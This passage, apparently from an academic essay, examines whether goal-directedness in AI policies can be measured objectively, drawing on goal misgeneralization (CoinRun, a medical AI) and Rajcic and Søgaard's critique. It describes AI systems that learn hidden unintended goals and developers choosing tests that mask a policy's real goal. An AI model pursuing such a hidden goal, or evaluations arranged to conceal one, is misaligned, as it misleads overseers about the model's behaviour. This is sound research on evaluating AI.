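The last row matters most for goal misgeneralization. The AI may have learned to pursue something that correlated with recovery during training, just as the agent in CoinRun learned to move right. If we know nothing about how that thing relates to recovery, we can't use the AI's past behaviour to predict what it will do with the new patients. Yet we often want to predict its behaviour because we are unsure what it is pursuing.

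Even in the first row, the AI could switch to the old treatment without its goal changing. So unexpected behaviour in a new environment isn't in itself evidence of a new goal. It may reflect a belief that hadn't affected the AI's behaviour before because the situation had never arisen.

Some beliefs would remain hidden even with unlimited data from the original environment. Bellot and colleagues define a decision as fair, from the AI's point of view, if the AI believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Any behaviour is compatible with this belief, so we cannot conclude from behaviour alone that an AI meant to be unfair.

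These limits apply to an ideal agent. A real policy that doesn't always maximize expected utility, or has no consistent beliefs, may be even harder to predict.

### Whether the goal is in the observer's model

Rajcic and Søgaard's more basic objection is that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well the observer's formal model fits a system, not a property of the system. They argue in part that a more specific goal always fits the same behaviour. For example, a tennis player who wins quickly may have been aiming to win quickly or only to win.

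It can also be unclear what counts as reaching a goal. A mouse that wants cheese may or may not want cream cheese, and legal ownership of some cheese probably wouldn't satisfy it. The agent may also identify its goal differently than we do. A mouse might find cheese by searching for anything yellow, and an astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus even if she doesn't know they are the same.

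Most formal measures also assume a single agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can both smell the cheese and see each other move. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which is true. The mice's decisions then form a loop in a standard causal diagram, so the usual calculations no longer work. Game theory can handle this, but the observer first has to decide whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculations quickly become too large.

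Looking inside a system does not necessarily reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The evidence is limited because they used only two artificial tasks and two kinds of classifier.

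A measure of a policy's competence depends on the goal and the family of test environments, but we can state both when we report it. A car's fuel consumption similarly depends on speed, load and temperature, so a figure in litres per 100 km means little unless we know the test conditions. Once we know them, the figure is a fact about the car. In the same way, a competence score is a fact about the policy once we know the goal and the tests.

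This works well for the tennis player. If it matters whether she wants to win or to win quickly, we can watch her in matches where playing fast increases the risk of losing. We can't test every possible refinement of the goal, but we can list the ones that matter to us and find matches that distinguish them. For the mouse, we can offer cream cheese, or something yellow that isn't cheese, to see whether it seeks cheese or yellow things.

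Competence is harder to measure when other agents are present, but it can be done. Chess ratings, for example, are based on players' results against many opponents. In an experiment with two mice, we could make the second mouse's behaviour part of the environment, for example by using a mechanical mouse that follows a known rule, and vary the rule across the test environments. This would not be enough if the second mouse were real and learned from the first, because its behaviour would then partly depend on the mouse we were testing, and we would no longer control the conditions.

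A score is always relative to a list of candidate goals and environments that someone has to choose. A developer can choose layouts in which a policy's real goal and its intended goal lead to the same behavior, just as a manufacturer can choose flattering conditions for a fuel test. If an objective measure has to identify a system's one true goal without any such choices, Rajcic and Søgaard are right that we don't have such a measure.

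The results aren't subjective just because they depend on such choices. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state the underlying assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings. Arghal and colleagues come close to meeting these conditions by specifying the target, grid sizes and wall densities, although they cite the same objection as a reason to examine a model's internal activity as well.

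The harder problem for the reply is prediction. Testers want to know what a policy will do in environments they haven't tried, just as drivers want to know how much fuel a car will use on their own roads. Stating the test family makes a result repeatable but doesn't extend it beyond that family. The medical AI's record was complete and correct for its original patients, but it was consistent with either treatment for the new ones.
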